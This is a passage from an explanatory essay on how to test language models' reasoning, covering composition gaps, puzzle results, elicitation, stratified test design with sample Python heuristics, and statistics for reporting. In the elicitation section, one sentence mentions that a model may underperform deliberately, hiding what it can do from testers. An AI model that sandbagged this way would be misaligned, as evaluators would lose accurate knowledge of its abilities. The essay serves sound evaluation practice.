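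Errors that recur in particular positions look more like the result of a heuristic than like slips, but they don't necessarily mean that the model lacks the ability. When Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini predict eight moves at a time and combined the overlapping predictions, it could solve Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces per colour, but it failed beyond 11 when asked for single moves. Which moves were hard also differed between models, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

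Their prompt tests execution better than the one in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The algorithm that paper supplies for Checkers Jumping tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search.

### The composition gap

Testers can also compare a long task with its parts. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first is a number in the second. If a model solves 90% of the first problems and 80% of the second ones when it gets them separately, accumulated errors alone would let it solve 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the pairs. The composition gap is the difference between the measured and the expected accuracy:

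Δ = S_pair − S₁ × S₂.

The gaps below are in percentage points, from tests with 1,200 items each.

| Model family | Larger or dearer model | Smaller or cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o: −1.1 | GPT-4o mini: −14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Pro: −5.8 | Flash: −11.3 |
| Llama 3 | 70B: −4.9 | 8B: −27.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 27B: −18.0 | 9B: −37.3 |

For GPT-4o, ordinary errors on two separate problems account for nearly all of the failures. The larger gaps need another explanation, but it needn't be a heuristic. Some models did worse on the first problem because a second one followed, although the first doesn't depend on it. Models also failed on the second problem after solving the first. A tester could add a control that puts two unconnected problems in one prompt, to distinguish distraction from trouble connecting the problems.

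The same comparison works for Hanoi, because moving eight disks means moving seven, then the largest, then the seven again. A model that solves 83% of seven-disk puzzles should solve about 0.83², or 69%, of eight-disk ones. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies for six models, including these for o4-mini. Where a row adds two disks, the expected accuracy is the fourth power of the accuracy in the row above.

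| Disks | Measured accuracy | Expected from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | – |
| 6 | 95% | 98% |
| 7 | 83% | 90% |
| 8 | 61% | 69% |
| 10 | 22% | 14% |
| 12 | 4% | 0.2% |

Accuracy falls a little faster than accumulated errors would predict up to eight disks, and more slowly than predicted after that. Differences in care between attempts would produce a slower fall, because the careful ones go longest without an error. Nothing in these figures suggests that o4-mini suddenly lacks the procedure at some size. The figures should be treated with some caution, however, because Igbinedion and colleagues report using 30 problems per size, and no number of right answers out of 30 gives 99%.

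### Attempts that stop early

The composition gap doesn't distinguish between types of failure, and a model can fail without making a wrong move. Igbinedion and colleagues used a language model to search the tested models' written reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out, and counted failures with such remarks as giving up. By this measure, giving up accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 20% of o4-mini's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

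Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy nevertheless fell much like o4-mini's, from 74% at seven disks to 41% at eight and 8% at ten. The shape of the accuracy curve therefore doesn't show whether a model made a mistake or stopped before finishing the puzzle.

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that the models abandon puzzles they could solve. This can't be right for Claude with 12 disks, because the full answer doesn't fit in the 64,000 tokens they allowed. They estimate that each move takes about 25 tokens in Claude's encoding, so a full answer needs about 102,000. Stopping was reasonable in that case. The classification is also rough. Compared with human labels on 50 samples, it had a false-positive rate of 21% and missed 20% of the real cases.

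A training experiment suggests that most of the attempts abandoned early would have failed anyway. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on successful Hanoi solutions whose reasoning expressed no concern about length. The training puzzles all had even numbers of disks, and the test puzzles had odd numbers. At seven disks, the rate of such concerns fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved two of 30 puzzles, up from one. At five disks, it solved 25, up from 23.

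Utsho and colleagues also distinguish a "fail", where a model gives a complete but invalid solution, from a "collapse", where it gives no complete, readable solution within its token budget. Across nine kinds of puzzle, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% and hardly ever collapsed. Nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's attempts were collapses, so its low accuracy is weak evidence about which procedures it has. It would be better to report cut-off and unreadable answers separately too, because they have different remedies.

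Their results, published in April 2026, show that newer models still had limits on these puzzles. All six models solved the two easiest levels of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. On River Crossing, only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained reliable as the difficulty rose. On Checkers Jumping, GPT-5 Pro kept succeeding up to a higher level than the others, but every model failed at the hardest levels. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than these, so the limits have probably changed.

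### Elicitation, and what it can add

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to AI systems, which can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability it targets. *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found that more demanding ways of asking, such as having a model produce an answer instead of rating answers it is given, lowered the scores of small models more than those of large ones.

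Elicitation tries to remove these obstacles. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks testers to separate real failures from spurious failures that modest further work on the model or its tools could fix. The AI Security Institute and model developers also work on elicitation before concluding that an ability is absent. The usual methods can remove an obstacle, but most can also supply part of the ability being tested.

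| Change to the test | Failure it can remove | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer prompt | misread task, unreadable answer | hints about the solution |
| Solved examples | unfamiliar task or format | the procedure itself |
| Larger token budget | answer cut off | room for trial and error |
| Several attempts | random slips | lucky guesses, if the best attempt counts |
| Tools, such as running code | slips in execution | the execution, or a ready-made solver |
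| Fine-tuning | habits such as stopping early | a new procedure |

Repeated attempts need particular care when there are few possible answers. A model that guesses five times on a yes/no question is right at least once 97% of the time. A majority vote avoids this problem because a guessing model still scores only 50% on average.

Weak elicitation probably explains some results in *When Reasoning Collapses*, where Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues (2026) tested five models on ProofWriter and on questions about family relationships. On ProofWriter at depth four, GPT-5 scored 90% when the prompt asked only for the answer and 0% when it allowed intermediate steps first. The paper attributes this to a breakdown in reasoning, but it is more likely that the scoring program failed to find the answer in the longer text, or that the model never gave one in the required form. Even a model that guessed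 among ProofWriter's three answers would get all 20 items at one depth wrong only about three times in 10,000. A tester who sees a score far below chance should read the raw outputs before drawing conclusions about reasoning.

The test setup still matters for the strongest models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special setup to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments with no stated rules or goals.

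Letting a model answer in code can overstate what it can do by itself. When Hosseini and colleagues asked for Python programs instead of written solutions, accuracy on paired problems rose by 149% in relative terms for Mistral 7B but only 2% for Llama 3 70B. The computer did the arithmetic, which removed one source of errors. But the solved examples in the prompt also put the first problem in its own function and passed its result to the second. This showed the models how to link the problems, which was the skill the pairs were meant to test.

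Fine-tuning can go further and teach the whole task. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained T5 on the same four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 and tested it on sizes 8 to 10. T5 solved 81% of the larger Blocks World puzzles. This is evidence that T5 can learn a procedure that extends beyond its training sizes, but not that it had one before fine-tuning. On River Crossing, every model scored 0% even at the sizes used in training, so size alone can't explain the failure.

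A model may also underperform deliberately, in which case a clearer prompt or a larger budget may not reveal what it can do.

A tester can train a model on one task and test it on another to tell whether training taught an ability or brought out one the model already had. Igbinedion and colleagues took the model they had fine-tuned on Hanoi and tested it on grid mazes, whose solutions it had not seen during fine-tuning. On the smallest grids, it found the shortest path in nine of 30 cases, up from one. Since Hanoi solutions contain no mazes, most of this gain probably came from abilities the model already had. But a control model, trained on successful Hanoi reasoning that still included concerns about length, solved seven of the 30. Removing those concerns from the training data therefore explains little of the improvement, and more general habits, such as working through every step, may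 explain the rest.

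## Building a stratified test, with numbers

A tester can start from the rules a model might follow and choose test items so that each rule fails on at least one. This example uses a small version of the variable-tracing task, in which every value is 0 or 1 and each letter gets a value only once.

### Heuristics as programs

The tester first lists candidate heuristics, which can come from earlier studies, from a model's errors in a small trial, or from the way the sampler builds its items. The next step is to write each one as a short program that takes the same input as the model. Here are four in Python:

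```python
# prog is a list of pairs: ("a", 1) for a = 1, ("b", "a") for b = a

def first_line(prog, query):
    return prog[0][1]

def most_common(prog, query):
    digits = [v for name, v in prog if v in (0, 1)]
    return 1 if 2 * sum(digits) > len(digits) else 0

def two_steps(prog, query):
    value = dict(prog)
    v = value[query]
    v = value.get(v, v)
    return v if v in (0, 1) else None

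def longest_chain(prog, query):
    length, start = {}, {}
    for name, v in prog:
        length[name] = length.get(v, 0) + 1
        start[name] = start.get(v, v)
    return start[max(length, key=length.get)]
```

The third rule follows at most two assignments, so it needs a fallback for when it hasn't reached a digit. The fallback can be 0 or the digit that starts the longest chain. The tester also writes the correct procedure as a program. If that program scores below 100%, the answer key has a mistake.

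Suppose each program in the draft test has 16 lines. The chain that leads to the query has one to four assignments and starts on line 1, 5, 9 or 13, with all combinations equally common. Each remaining line assigns a random digit to a letter that no other line uses. The longest-chain rule scores 90.6%, and the two-step rule with the longest chain as its fallback scores 100%. The draft has no separating items for that combined rule, because any chain of two or more assignments leads to the query.

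### Features that make the heuristics fail

The tester needs a feature that changes what the rules predict, which here is the type of distractor. Adding more items from the same sampler wouldn't help. The examples below use a chain of two assignments, a = 1 and b = a, and the query b.

| Distractor type | Extra lines | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | c = 0, d = 1 | digits that no other line copies |
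| Branches | e = a, f = b | extra copying lines that can't lead to a wrong answer |
| Rival chain | g = 0, h = g, k = h | a longer chain that starts from the wrong digit |

Branches and rival chains add the same number of copying lines, so if a model fails only on rival chains, the extra lines alone don't explain the failure. The rival chain starts on line 1 unless the real chain does, so the first-line rule also fails.

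Crossing four depths, four starting lines, three distractor types and two answers gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 cells, but some may be impossible. A chain of depth 4 with its branches needs seven lines after the first digit, and in a 16-line program only three lines follow line 13. So the branch type at depths 3 and 4 can't start on line 13, which rules out four cells. The tester can mark these as impossible and leave them out of every average, or lengthen all the programs to 20 lines to make all 96 cells possible. For larger designs, the tester can track such constraints with a tool like ACTS, which Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) describe in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*.

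All the items in a cell have the same correct answer, so both answers are equally common at every depth, starting line and distractor type. Everything else, including the letters and the spacing of the chain, varies at random within a cell. The tester then runs the heuristics again.

| Rule | Draft | Loose | Branches | Rival chain | All 96 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
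| Digit on the first line | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Most common digit | 60.5% | 59.3% | 60.2% | 50% | 56.5% |
| Two steps, otherwise 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Longest chain | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% | 0% | 63.5% |
| Two steps, otherwise longest chain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83.3% |
| Full trace | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The most-common-digit rule beats guessing because the count includes the answer's own digit. This small advantage does no harm, since the rule still fails often in every cell. The combined rule fails in exactly the 16 cells that have a rival chain at depth 3 or 4. If any rule still scored perfectly, the tester would have to add a feature, or a new value of an existing one, and rerun all the rules.

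### How many items each cell needs

If a model has a true error rate p and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n items right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate after n items without an error:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

| Items per cell, no errors | 3/n | Exact upper bound | Items in 96 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
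| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 1,920 |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 5,760 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 28,800 |

A single error in 60 items raises the bound from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

Showing that a model is at least 99% reliable in a cell takes 300 items, but ruling out a heuristic takes far fewer. A rule that only guesses 0 or 1 at random in a cell gets ten items in a row right about once in 1,000 attempts, so ten items per cell are enough to rule out guessing.

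The tester can also combine cells. Each pairing of a depth with a distractor type covers eight of the 96 cells (four starting lines times two answers), so 20 items per cell gives 160 items per pairing. If the model gets all 160 right, its average error rate over those eight cells is at most 1.9%, though the rate in any one cell could be much higher. If it gets 5,760 out of 5,760 items right, its overall error rate is at most about 0.05%, but only for a mixture in which all cells are equally common.

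### Testing fewer combinations

A full crossing grows quickly. Adding a fifth feature with four values would raise the number of cells from 96 to 384. Two smaller designs are common. In a one-factor-at-a-time design, the tester picks a starting cell and changes one feature while keeping the others fixed. In a pairwise design, every value of each feature appears at least once with every value of every other feature.

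| Design | Cells | Items at 60 per cell | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 10 | 600 | failures that need two particular values together |
| Pairwise | 16 | 960 | failures that need three or more |
| Full crossing | 96 | 5,760 | failures that depend on a feature left out of the design |

Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, illustrates the weakness of the first design with rabbits. A doe alone in a hutch produces no young, and neither does a buck alone, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither matters. Box also describes an experiment at the company SKF where changing two features of a ball bearing together made it last five times as long. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades without discovering this, probably, Box suggests, because engineers had been changing one factor at a time.

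A test that changes one factor at a time can miss the combined rule in the tracing task. Suppose the starting cell has depth 1, line 1, loose distractors and the answer 0. Every cell in the test then has depth 1, loose distractors or both, so the rule scores 100% on all ten cells.

A pairwise design catches it. The table gives one with 16 cells, where each entry is the distractor type and the right answer.

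| Depth | Line 1 | Line 5 | Line 9 | Line 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loose, 0 | branches, 1 | rival, 1 | loose, 0 |
| 2 | branches, 0 | loose, 1 | branches, 1 | rival, 0 |
| 3 | rival, 1 | rival, 0 | loose, 0 | branches, 1 |
| 4 | loose, 1 | rival, 0 | branches, 0 | loose, 1 |

The combined rule fails in three of these cells, the two with rival chains at depth 3 and the one at depth 4. But the design includes only 16 of the 48 combinations of depth, line and distractor type. A model that failed only with a rival chain at depth 4 starting on line 13 would get every item on this test right.

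The case for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software, where, according to Kuhn and colleagues, most failures involve only one or two parameters and none found so far involves more than six. This pattern may not hold for trained models, which lack the explicit conditions of handwritten programs, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models on questions about images after damaging the image, the wording of the question, or both. Two Qwen models answered 540 and 658 questions correctly both without damage and after each of 40 single changes, yet 29% and 26% of those questions failed in at least one of 400 combinations. Pairwise sets of 25 combinations found only 53% and 57% of these vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest damage found 65% and 68%, and starting with the combinations on which other models had failed found 80%.

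Their test follows individual questions across conditions, so these percentages don't apply to a test that averages many items in a cell. But the last result suggests that a small test should cover all pairs first, then add the cells where the listed heuristics or earlier models fail.

### Reporting the results

The main result is the full table of cells, with the number of items in each, because systems with the same average can have very different patterns of success, as Burnell et al. (2022) found in *Not a Number*. With 96 cells, a paper can print the results for the most informative pair of features and put the rest in an appendix. For the combined rule, that pair is depth and distractor type.

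| Depth | Loose | Branches | Rival chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If the tester reported each feature separately, the rule would score 67% at depths 3 and 4 and 50% on rival chains, which would suggest one problem with depth and another with rival chains. The interaction shows that these are the same problem. It is the effect of a rival chain at high depth minus its effect at low depth, or (0 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −100 points.

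An aggregate score is still useful if the tester states its weights. The combined rule scores 83.3% when all cells count equally. If the weights instead match the programs that users will submit, with rival chains making up only 5% of them and all depths equally common, it scores 97.5%.

Testers should also publish the model's answer to every item. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, called for this, along with breakdowns by feature and labels for every item. One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full, though the share may have changed since. Item-level results are particularly useful for testing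 heuristics because someone who thinks of a new rule years later can run it on the old items and compare its answers with the model's, even if the model is no longer available.

### The worst cell looks bad by chance

Readers naturally look for the lowest number in the table, usually called worst-group accuracy, and it can be very informative. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) trained standard models of the time on three tasks.

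| Task | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds, on water or land backgrounds | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair, in photos of men and women | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Language inference (MNLI), with and without negation | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These tasks have only four or six groups. With 96 cells, the lowest score is a poor guide to any real weakness. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time in every cell, and each cell has 60 items. It then makes three errors per cell on average. The chance of eight or more errors in a given cell is just under 1%, so the chance that at least one of the 96 cells has eight or more is

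1 − 0.9902⁹⁶ = 61%.

On average, the lowest cell scores about 87%, although nothing is wrong with it. With 20 items per cell, it scores about 80%.

Researchers who study subgroups in clinical trials have the same problem. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) reports simulations in which ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time for a subgroup chosen in advance, but only 81% of the time for whichever subgroup looked worst.

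The simplest remedy is to generate a confirmation sample of, say, 300 new items for the worst cell and report the score on them separately. If the first result was chance, the new score should be close to 95%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. The new score has no selection bias because the tester chose the cell before seeing the new items.

If new items aren't available, the tester can use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% by the number of cells, which gives 0.05/96, or about 0.0005. A cell then needs at least 11 errors in 60 items to count as less than 95% accurate, so the test misses milder weaknesses. Cells that the tester named in advance because a particular heuristic should fail there need only a small correction for the number of cells named.

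The third remedy is partial pooling, which moves each cell's score towards the value one would expect from the other cells. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use the estimate

w · (the cell's own accuracy) + (1 − w) · (its predicted accuracy), where w = A/(A + σ²).

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the cell's score, and A measures how much the true accuracies vary around the predictions. Small cells have a large σ², so their estimates move the most. On multiple-choice benchmarks with many topics, this adjustment reduced the average squared error by about 30% compared with using each topic's own average.

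Partial pooling can almost hide the weak cells that a tester needs to see to find heuristics. Suppose one cell has a true accuracy of 75% and the other 95 cells have 95%, with 60 items in each. If the predicted accuracy is just the overall average, A is only about 0.0004, while σ² for the weak cell is 0.0031. That makes w about 0.12, so the estimate for the weak cell is over 92%. Predicting each cell's accuracy from its features reduces this problem. Fogliato and colleagues use features of the topic and the model, and a tester could likewise use the depth, the distractor type and whether each listed heuristic fails in that cell. The raw scores should still appear next to the pooled ones.

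Averaging the accuracy of the few lowest groups also gives a steadier figure. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets with many groups, reports that worst-group accuracy could fall almost to zero as the number of groups grew, even when overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Choosing training settings by the average of the three worst groups, rather than by the single worst group, gave better worst-group accuracy on the test set.

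### Items that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each item provides independent evidence. Suppose the tester writes six base programs for a cell and makes ten versions of each by changing the letters. If the model always gets all ten versions of a program right or all ten wrong, the 60 items provide only as much evidence as six. A perfect score then bounds the error rate at 39%, whereas 60 independent items would bound it at 5%.

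Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much this matters on real benchmarks. DROP, for example, includes many questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math problems in several languages. Miller treated each passage or problem as a cluster and calculated standard errors that allow for similar results within a cluster.

| Benchmark | Standard error, assuming independence | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
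|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. A model's repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. They reduce the noise from randomness in its answers but don't add new questions.

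Related items make comparisons between cells more precise. If the tester builds the loose, branch and rival versions from the same base program, each base serves as its own control. The same is true for two models that take the same test. By Miller's formula, if their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, analysing the differences question by question halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Software such as *evalci* (2026) does these calculations from item-level results, and mixed models extend them to comparisons of many models (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026).

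### Strata with different guessing rates

In the tracing test, guessing gives 50% accuracy at every depth and for every distractor type. When the guessing rate differs between strata, as in the graph problems with different numbers of branches, a common correction is (a − g)/(1 − g), where a is the accuracy and g is the guessing rate. An accuracy of 60% becomes 20% when there are two equally likely answers and 56% when there are ten.

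The guessing rate also depends on how evenly the answers are spread. *InformedXRD* (Friedman, Baggett and colleagues, 2026) studied models that identify a crystal's type of symmetry from its X-ray pattern. It grouped 473 measured patterns by how well a conventional fitting program could handle them. Always naming the most common type in a group would give the right answer 12.2% of the time in one of the better groups and 28.4% in the worst group, which has fewer types.

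One model scored 11.0% in one group and 6.8% in the worst group. When Friedman and colleagues reweighted the groups to the same mix of types, the scores became 13.2% and 10.8%, so differences in the mix explained about 45% of the gap. The rest could be due to chance, because the original scores correspond to only 19 right answers out of 172 and 5 out of 74.

They also checked whether the model used the patterns at all. The model listed the right type among its first five choices 50.7% of the time, while a fixed list of the five most common types scored 51.4%. They then kept the model's lists and shuffled the right answers among the patterns 10,000 times. The average score fell only to 48.5%, so the patterns contributed about two points. A tester can run both checks in any stratum without access to the model.

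### Finding weak groups that nobody defined

Even a full crossing misses a weakness that depends on an unlisted feature. To find such weaknesses, slice discovery methods look for groups of items on which a model does unusually badly. Early methods tried combinations of known labels. *Domino* (2022) instead looks for groups among embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar items close together. The paper tests such methods in settings where the weak groups are already known and counts how often a method finds them.

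Low accuracy alone doesn't make a group useful. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random selection of a model's errors has low accuracy but nothing else in common. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) compared several methods for vision models and found that Domino's descriptions could be too generic to help. Domino's top group contained 64% of all the objects the model had missed, which is too broad to point to a cause.

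Human help can narrow the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), language models identified toxic comments, and a program chose which of their errors a person should check. For several groups, the program needed only 2% to 10% of the available group labels to do well. People had already defined these groups, so the experiment doesn't show that the method finds new ones.

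A group found this way is biased in the same way as the worst of the 96 cells, and usually more strongly, because the search may have tried thousands of groups. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore requires separating the search from the confirmation. In the tracing task, the tester could search half of the errors for a pattern, such as letters that look alike. The tester could then write a rule that generates more items with that pattern and test the model on the new items. If the weakness is real, the pattern becomes a new feature in the design.

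### Labelling structure in natural data

The tester knows the depth and distractors of every generated item, but has to label such features afterwards in real-world text or images. A program can reliably label some features, such as the number of carries in a sum, the position of an answer in a document or the number of words two sentences share. Others need human judgement or an outside tool, like the fitting program that Friedman and colleagues used. The tool should be independent of the model being tested, because calling an item "hard" when the model gets it wrong would guarantee low accuracy on hard items.

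The labels also have to capture whatever makes the items difficult. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They gave each image four labels: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark it is, and its region on a map that another network made of the images. They split the test images into those with a pair of labels that never occurred together in training and those without. At 45 degrees of rotation, the network scored 18% on images with a new pair and 49% on the others. Without the map label, new pairs had no relation to accuracy, because rotation hardly changes the other three labels.

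Labelling mistakes make strata look more alike. Suppose a test has an easy stratum and a hard one, and 10% of the items in each belong in the other. A rule that is always right on easy items and always wrong on hard ones will then score 90% and 10% instead of 100% and 0%. A tester should have two people label a sample and report how often the two agree.

Natural data also fill the cells unevenly. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) divided a set of diabetes records by several characteristics at once, and almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 people. The tester can collect more examples for the small cells, edit existing examples to make new ones, or combine neighbouring cells before looking at the results.

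### After the design is public

A published test loses some of its value because developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. Generating new items for every evaluation prevents a model from passing by memorising answers, but the model can still learn the test's design. After training on sentences from the HANS templates, for example, BERT correctly classified new sentences from the same templates. In the tracing task, a model trained on the three distractor types could learn a rule for each.

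A tester can therefore keep some strata private as well as some items. The public test might have depths 1 to 4 and the three distractor types, while the private one adds depth 6, a fourth distractor type, and programs that write "let b equal a" instead of "b = a". If the tester publishes a cryptographic hash of the private generator in advance, others can later verify that nobody changed the generator after seeing the results.

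A model that does well on the public strata and badly on the private ones may have learned the public design, or the private strata may be harder. To separate these explanations, the tester can run both parts on models from before the publication date. If the gap is 3 points for those models and 20 for a newer one, training on the public design is the more likely explanation. The tester also needs to replace the private strata from time to time, because each evaluation through a company's servers exposes the questions to that company.
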